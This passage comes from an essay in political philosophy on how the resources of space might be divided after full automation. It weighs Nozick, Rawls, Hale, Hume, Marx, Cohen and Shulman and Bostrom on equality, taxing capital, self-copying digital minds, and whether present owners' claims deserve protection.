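Sparrow argues that people would be free only if the AI couldn't abuse its power, so a designer's promise that it would never choose to isn't enough. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way. A democratic government can pass his test because citizens can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. They would have no such control over a nightwatchman that nobody could overpower, so it would fail the test even if it respected every vote.

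This may be too strict. Any sixty residents of the town could gang up on the other forty, but we don't usually call the whole town unfree. Freedom may depend on how difficult it would be to abuse power, and a proven limit in an AI's design could be harder to get around than a constitution. People might also accept some dependence in exchange for an end to disease and war, and Sparrow grants that there could be circumstances in which they should.

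But fear of depending on an AI isn't a reason to prefer unequal shares to equal ones, because an AI that could protect Hugo's thousand galaxies from everyone who wanted them could also take them away.

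## What enforcing equality would take

After an equal division, people's holdings would become unequal again as they saved and spent at different rates, so enforcing equality would take continual redistribution.

### A concert in the equal town

Nozick built his best-known argument against equality on this fact. Suppose the hypothetical town has divided its $6 billion equally, so each of its 100 residents has $60 million. One of them is a singer, and the other 99 gladly pay her $1 million each for a concert. She now has $159 million and everyone else has $59 million. In Nozick's own version, a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer.

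The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* raises two problems for restoring the equal division. First, if the division was just and everyone paid willingly, it is hard to say how the result became unjust. A resident who skipped the concert would still have $60 million, and Essential Scholars (2023), a site about political thinkers, makes a similar point about people who don't care for basketball. Second, if the residents really owned their money, they were surely free to spend it on a concert. Hillel Steiner, a left-libertarian, joked that theories requiring this kind of correction "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

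Rawls replied that a fair system would announce its taxes in advance. If the singer knew before the concert that the town took 70 percent of large windfalls, she could expect to keep only about $30 million of the $99 million, and the council has taken nothing she was entitled to expect. Nozick's defenders can answer that the rules would have to keep changing as people's tastes and skills changed. Rawls accepted that even a just society would always need some adjustments.

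Nozick claimed that no pattern can last "without continuous interference with people's lives", but how much interference it takes depends on how exact the pattern has to be. Suppose two people start equal and one person's holding grows a percentage point a year faster. A rule that allowed gaps of up to 10 percent would require a correction about every ten years, while one that allowed tenfold gaps would require a correction about every 230 years, unless one of them suddenly lost a fortune.

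Over long distances, even rare corrections become impossible, because people in most settled galaxies could never send a message home. People could divide the reachable universe equally at the start, and local authorities could then keep shares equal within each region, but nobody could keep them equal everywhere.

### Property needs enforcement too

Protecting unequal property also takes continuing interference. Hugo owns 100 trillion stars and uses few of them. If Ivy sends a ship to an idle one, somebody has to stop her, and be ready to do so for as long as Hugo's title lasts.

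The American legal scholar Robert Hale (1923) made this point in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. He argued that a government protecting property does something "quite apart from merely keeping the peace". In a passage that the blogger Vienneau (2006) quotes, he explains that it also uses force against people who peacefully use what somebody else owns. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005) quotes G. A. Cohen's example of a landowner's field. A government interferes with the owner if it lets the public camp there, and with the campers if it doesn't.

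Some libertarians accept this. *More on Property, Freedom, and Coercion*, an essay on a libertarian site, describes property rights as enforceable licenses to interfere with other people. But Bleeding Heart Libertarian objects in *Are Markets Coercive?* that Hale's reasoning would also imply that someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it. The kidney case shows that keeping others away from something can be justified, but it doesn't show that Hugo's reasons for keeping Ivy away from an idle star are as good as a person's reasons for keeping both kidneys.

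So the fact that equality requires interference can't decide the matter. The writer Julian Sanchez, who is sympathetic to Nozick, grants that the complaint about continuous interference has little force on its own. The complaint depends on the separate claim that the singer was entitled to the money.

Enforcing equality requires the authorities to know more than protecting existing claims does. A court can wait for Ivy to complain before it protects her moon, but an official who has to keep everyone equal must know what everyone owns, including what they would like to hide. Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), thought this would take a "most rigorous inquisition" and that so much authority would soon turn into tyranny. He also wondered who could hold such authority, since people with equal wealth would have nearly equal power.

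A superintelligent AI could enforce equality without owning anything, though everyone would then depend on it. But Forethought's nightwatchman, which would protect property, would already inspect large factories in every settled system. If people accept that much surveillance to protect their claims, enforcing equality might not require much more.

### Shares for whoever copies fastest

Dividing resources equally also requires deciding who gets a share. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what would happen if those with shares included digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly, so a digital population could grow as much in one human lifetime as a human population does in several centuries.

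Suppose 8 billion humans and one digital mind are each entitled to an equal share of 20 billion galaxies. If the digital mind and each of its copies make one new copy a day, they will outnumber the humans after 33 days, and each human's share will have fallen from 2.5 galaxies to 1.2. Ten days later, all the humans together will be entitled to less than a thousandth of the total. The need to build hardware would slow this down, but even with one doubling a year, the humans' share would fall that far in only 43 years.

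Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to a basic income. As the number of recipients grew, an equal payment would fall until it could support a digital mind but not a human. Basing payments on how much each recipient would benefit could be even worse for humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, using it for the digital minds would sustain 120 times as much life.

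The obvious remedy is to limit copying, but this might seem to violate the freedom to have children. Shulman and Bostrom answer by imagining that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Any society with a welfare system would surely restrict this, perhaps with quotas. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their one vote with the copies.

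If the same rule applied to galaxies, each original person would get one share and divide it among their copies. This would remove the reward for copying oneself, but after ten doublings each copy would own only 1/1,024 of a share. The copies didn't choose to be poor, any more than the children of someone who sold a galaxy did. So even if every original person gets an equal share, the people who exist later could be very unequal.

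Ordinary births raise the same problem more slowly. Today parents with more children usually leave less to each, and Trammell and Patel point out that a permanent cap on inequality would remove this penalty. The future could then belong to whichever groups had the most children. If one group doubled in every generation while the rest of the population stayed the same size, it would be 1,024 times as large after ten generations, and equal shares per person would give it nearly everything.

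Honoring existing claims largely avoids this, because a child or copy owns only what somebody gives it. But the claims would still be at risk in a democracy where every digital mind could vote. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a large digital majority would control property law as well as welfare payments.

### Taxing capital

If people agreed on who counts, they would still need a way to limit inequality. Trammell and Patel mainly propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would take a larger fraction of larger fortunes. They think full automation would remove one of the main objections to high taxes, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work.

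But the tax would slow growth more than it does now. Today long-run growth comes mainly from labor-saving inventions, so if people save less, the economy ends up smaller but its long-run growth rate stays the same. Once machines can build more machines without human help, the growth rate depends directly on how much people reinvest.

Suppose owners earn 5 percent a year and reinvest four-fifths of it, so the economy grows at 4 percent. If the government takes a fifth of their income and gives it to people who spend it all, growth falls to 3.2 percent. After a century, the untaxed economy is 55 times its original size and the taxed one 25 times. The loss would be smaller if the recipients saved some of the money, and larger if the tax discouraged the owners from saving.

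That would matter a great deal to anyone alive during that century, but it would have very little effect on the eventual division of space. If energy use grew at the same rates, it would reach the Sun's total output after about 770 years in the untaxed economy and 960 in the taxed one. At the rate Ord gives, fewer than 600 of the 20 billion galaxies would become unreachable during the delay.

The more immediate problem is that capital can leave. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor who has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. The lower-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at a 100 percent return. Robot factories could also operate at sea or in space, outside any country's territory.

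Governments can sometimes pressure tax havens. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. This worked because the American economy was much larger than Switzerland's. After full automation, a haven that attracted most of the world's machines might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Albrecht points out that people could avoid even a worldwide tax by saving less. Suppose savers want at least 3 percent after tax. If the government takes half, a machine must earn 6 percent before tax, and nobody will build one that earns only 5. With fewer machines, workers produce less and their wages fall. This is a good reason not to tax capital heavily while most people still live on wages. It no longer applies once wages have disappeared, but by then ordinary people may have lost the political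 power to pass the tax.

### Other taxes and forced spending

A flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds paid out equally, would slow growth less. Trammell and Patel explain that in an economy driven entirely by capital, it would distort neither what people buy nor when they buy it, since it takes the same fraction of spending every year.

A tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, would reduce inequality in what people consume but not in what they own. Suppose each of the ten richer residents of the unequal town spends $10 million a year, each of the ninety poorer ones spends $400,000, and the town adds a 25 percent tax. Everyone receives $340,000 back, so a poorer resident gains a net $240,000 and a richer one loses $2.16 million. But a rich resident who lives on $400,000 and reinvests everything else also gains $240,000 a year, so capital could still end up with whoever was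 most patient.

Trammell and Patel say that if unequal consumption were the only concern, the state might as well own all the capital and give everyone an equal income. AI-run companies could still compete with one another under state ownership. Trammell and Patel presume that the main reason for private ownership of capital is to keep power widely distributed, which a consumption tax alone wouldn't do.

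Inheritance taxes might do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital, because around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. But if people stop dying, there will be few inheritances to tax.

Taxes on natural resources avoid both slower growth and capital flight, because nobody can make less land or move it abroad. But they can't raise more than the resources earn, which is now only about 5 percent of income. If that share approaches 100 percent, as Trammell and Patel expect, a tax on starlight could eventually pay for almost complete equality.

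A government could also require people to spend. American foundations already have to pay out part of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel suggest a similar minimum for individuals, with the state confiscating any shortfall. If everyone earned a 5 percent annual return and had to spend at least a fifth of that return, no fortune could grow faster than 4 percent a year. Poor people might instead need a limit on spending, so that they couldn't use up what they and their heirs would live on.

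Officials would have to decide what counts as spending. Trammell and Patel expect some people to spend on things that resemble investment, such as research, and a fleet of private starships would be just as hard to classify. The rule would also become destructive once growth ended. If people had a fixed stock of energy and had to use up 4 percent of what remained each year, only two billionths of a billionth of the stock would be left after 1,000 years. It would be illegal to save energy for a very long, frugal life.

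### Shares that nobody can sell

Another option is to give everyone an equal share of space and forbid them to sell it, just as Americans can't sell their future Social Security benefits. The rule would prevent a repeat of the cheap voucher sales that followed the Soviet collapse.

This takes less interference than Nozick's argument suggests. The town's residents could still pay the singer out of what their shares produced each year, and nobody would take the money back from her. The courts would only have to refuse to enforce contracts that transferred the shares themselves. That would be enough because, on Hale's view of property, a sale is worth little to the buyer unless the state will keep the seller out afterward.

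Besides sales, the rule would have to restrict leasing a galaxy for a billion years, using it as security for a loan, and mining it to sell the material. It would also block trades that helped both sides, such as the one between total utilitarians and people content with the Milky Way. And it would equalize only the original shares, since careful owners could still grow rich by saving what their galaxies produced.

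The supplement to *AI 2040* discusses allocating space in stages, which could give the rich a concession while keeping the outcome nearly equal. Suppose the town distributes a tenth of its $6 billion in proportion to existing wealth and later divides the rest equally. Each poorer resident ends up with $55 million and each richer one with $105 million. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.75 to 0.075.

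The concession might be larger than it looks, because the rich would have their money first and could use it to influence the later rounds. Somebody would also have to keep settlers out of the unallocated regions for centuries. And if each round gave every living person an equal share, people would have a reason to copy themselves just beforehand.

### If more hardly matters to the poor

These burdens would be easier to justify if equality did a lot of good. If the argument from abundance is right, it probably wouldn't, since people who are already rich gain little from having more. But by the same reasoning, the very rich would lose little by having less.

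If two people hold 1 and 1,000,000, equalizing their holdings gives each about 500,000. In base-10 logarithmic utility, the poorer person gains 5.7 and the richer one loses 0.3. If both holdings first grow a thousandfold, the gain and loss are the same. Abundance makes both people better off, but on Drexler's own assumption it doesn't reduce the benefit of equalizing.

A defender might say that well-being levels off faster than a logarithm. Both the gain and the loss would then become tiny after enough growth, but the loss would be smaller.

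| How both people value resources | Poorer person's gain, for each unit the richer one loses |
|---|---|
| Twice as much is always worth twice as much | 1 |
| Every doubling adds the same | 19 |
| Every doubling adds half as much as the one before | About 1 million |

The example favors the objection because the richer person keeps half. In a worldwide equal division, each of the 26 richest people would go from the equivalent of 5 million Milky Ways to 2.5 Milky Ways. On the logarithmic scale, each would lose 6.3, while the average adult in UBS's lowest group would gain only 1.8. The total gain would still be vastly greater than the total loss because billions of people would benefit, but the richest would have more to complain about than the two-person example suggests. They would also have to explain why 2.5 Milky Ways is too little for them if a small fraction of one is enough for everybody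 else.

The symmetry fails if the rich and the poor value resources differently. Suppose Hugo has linear values and Ivy wants nothing beyond her moon. Taking a galaxy from him to give to her would make him worse off without benefiting her. This could become common if people who always want more end up owning most of the wealth. But then a defender could no longer say that extra resources stop mattering once people are rich.

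Shulman and Bostrom use the same reasoning against human owners as a group. They imagine digital minds that get far more well-being from each unit of resources than humans do, and suggest a compromise in which these minds get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. They estimate that humans might find this at least 90 percent as good as having everything. Similarly, on the logarithmic scale, 0.01 percent of all the starlight in the reachable universe would give humans 88 percent of the possible gain over today. A billionaire who accepts this reasoning when the poor get the small share should also accept it when humanity does.

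### Plenty instead of justice

Hume granted that unequal property takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich. He still opposed equal division, because he thought that differences in skill and effort would immediately upset it, and that suppressing those qualities would make everyone poor. Full automation weakens the second reason, since production would no longer depend on human effort.

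He also asked what would happen to property if nature supplied everything anyone could want. If you took my apple, I could reach for another as good, so there would be no point in calling either apple mine. Property would become "an idle ceremonial". People already don't treat air as property.

If abundance were limitless, nobody would need to enforce equality, but nobody would need to honor existing claims either. The argument from abundance therefore works only if there is enough for small shares to satisfy people, but not so much that they stop caring who owns what. This might be true in space, where meals and medicine could become free while galaxies, which are limited in number, remained worth fighting over.

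Karl Marx expected plenty to end unequal claims, whereas Drexler's billionaires keep their starships in a world of plenty. Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, written in 1875, describes two phases of communism. In the earlier phase, workers receive goods in proportion to their labor, so stronger workers get more and those with large families have less per person. He thought society could stop keeping accounts of who was owed what, and give to each "according to his needs", only when wealth flowed "more abundantly" and people wanted to work for its own sake.

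G. A. Cohen thought that Marxists who expected history to bring both abundance and equality had become lazy about justice, because they saw little need to work out why equality was right. In his Gifford lecture in *Equality*, he recalls an uncle, a lifelong communist, who told him that morality had nothing to do with the struggle. Cohen argued that the Earth couldn't support limitless growth, so socialists would have to decide what a fair division was while resources were still scarce.

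In *What Makes Communism Possible?*, Kandiyali agrees that limitless abundance is unrealistic but doubts that Marx relied on it. On this reading, people in a communist society find fulfillment in providing what others need, so a fairly high level of production is enough. Kandiyali adds that abundance alone wouldn't provide care for children or sick people. Full automation might, if people were willing to let machines do it.

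Opening up space would temporarily remove the limits Cohen had in mind. He observed that demanding equality can seem "shrill" while the poor keep getting richer, and that large gaps become much harder to tolerate once average living standards have to fall. In a universe with a finite supply of energy, living standards will eventually have to fall. Ivy may not mind Hugo's thousand galaxies while her star is shining, but she probably will when it starts to fade, billions of years after he acquired them.

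### What owners can say

Defenders of existing claims can reply that this arithmetic is irrelevant, because people can have a right to things that would do more good elsewhere. Nozick thought that each person has a separate life, so a larger benefit to one doesn't make up for a sacrifice forced on another. He also thought that we can't tell from figures alone whether a distribution is just. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three people could have incomes of 12, 10 and 9 or of 20, 8 and 8. The first distribution is more equal, but it might arise only because the person with 12 is forced to work as a slave for the other two for one week a month.

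This is a serious reply on behalf of someone who built a house or saved for a pension. It is much weaker for claims to stars, which nobody has yet acquired in a way that would satisfy Nozick, let alone the stricter versions of Locke's proviso. Nozick's theory also requires people to give back what they or their predecessors took unjustly, so it wouldn't protect every fortune that exists today. Hume's theory protects owners even less. *Justice and Property* quotes his earlier argument that extreme abundance would destroy the idea of justice by making it useless. If so, a claim that served no purpose would have no authority left.

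Another reply is that the transition will be peaceful only if present owners agree to it. Shulman and Bostrom defend preserving human property on similar grounds, as a practical compromise that reduces conflict even if it isn't what the best moral theory would recommend. But an agreement only has to offer owners enough that they prefer it to fighting, which could be far less than a proportional share. It would also favor whoever was most dangerous. Shulman and Bostrom warn that basing people's shares on their bargaining power comes perilously close to "might makes right".

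Owners who expect to lose everything might act first by moving their capital abroad, rushing to build AI that obeys only them, or supporting a coup. Trammell and Patel are a little more hopeful. They note that people consider income from capital, especially inherited capital, less deserved than wages, so a state might be able to equalize it without making everyone fear for their other rights.

Much of the danger comes from threatening what people already have. Suppose the town announces, before it has any wealth from space, that everyone will keep their present holdings and share the new wealth equally. Each of the ten richest residents can expect $60.45 million, about 119 times what they have now. A proportional division would leave each of them with $510 million. If they value wealth logarithmically and would lose their share of the new wealth in a failed fight, they should fight for that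 division only if their chance of winning is above 69 percent.

In practice, present holdings are hard to separate from future gains. A company's stock price already includes the profits investors expect it to make. If governments announced that everyone would share the resources of space equally, stock in AI companies might fall the same day, and its owners would say they had lost something they already had.
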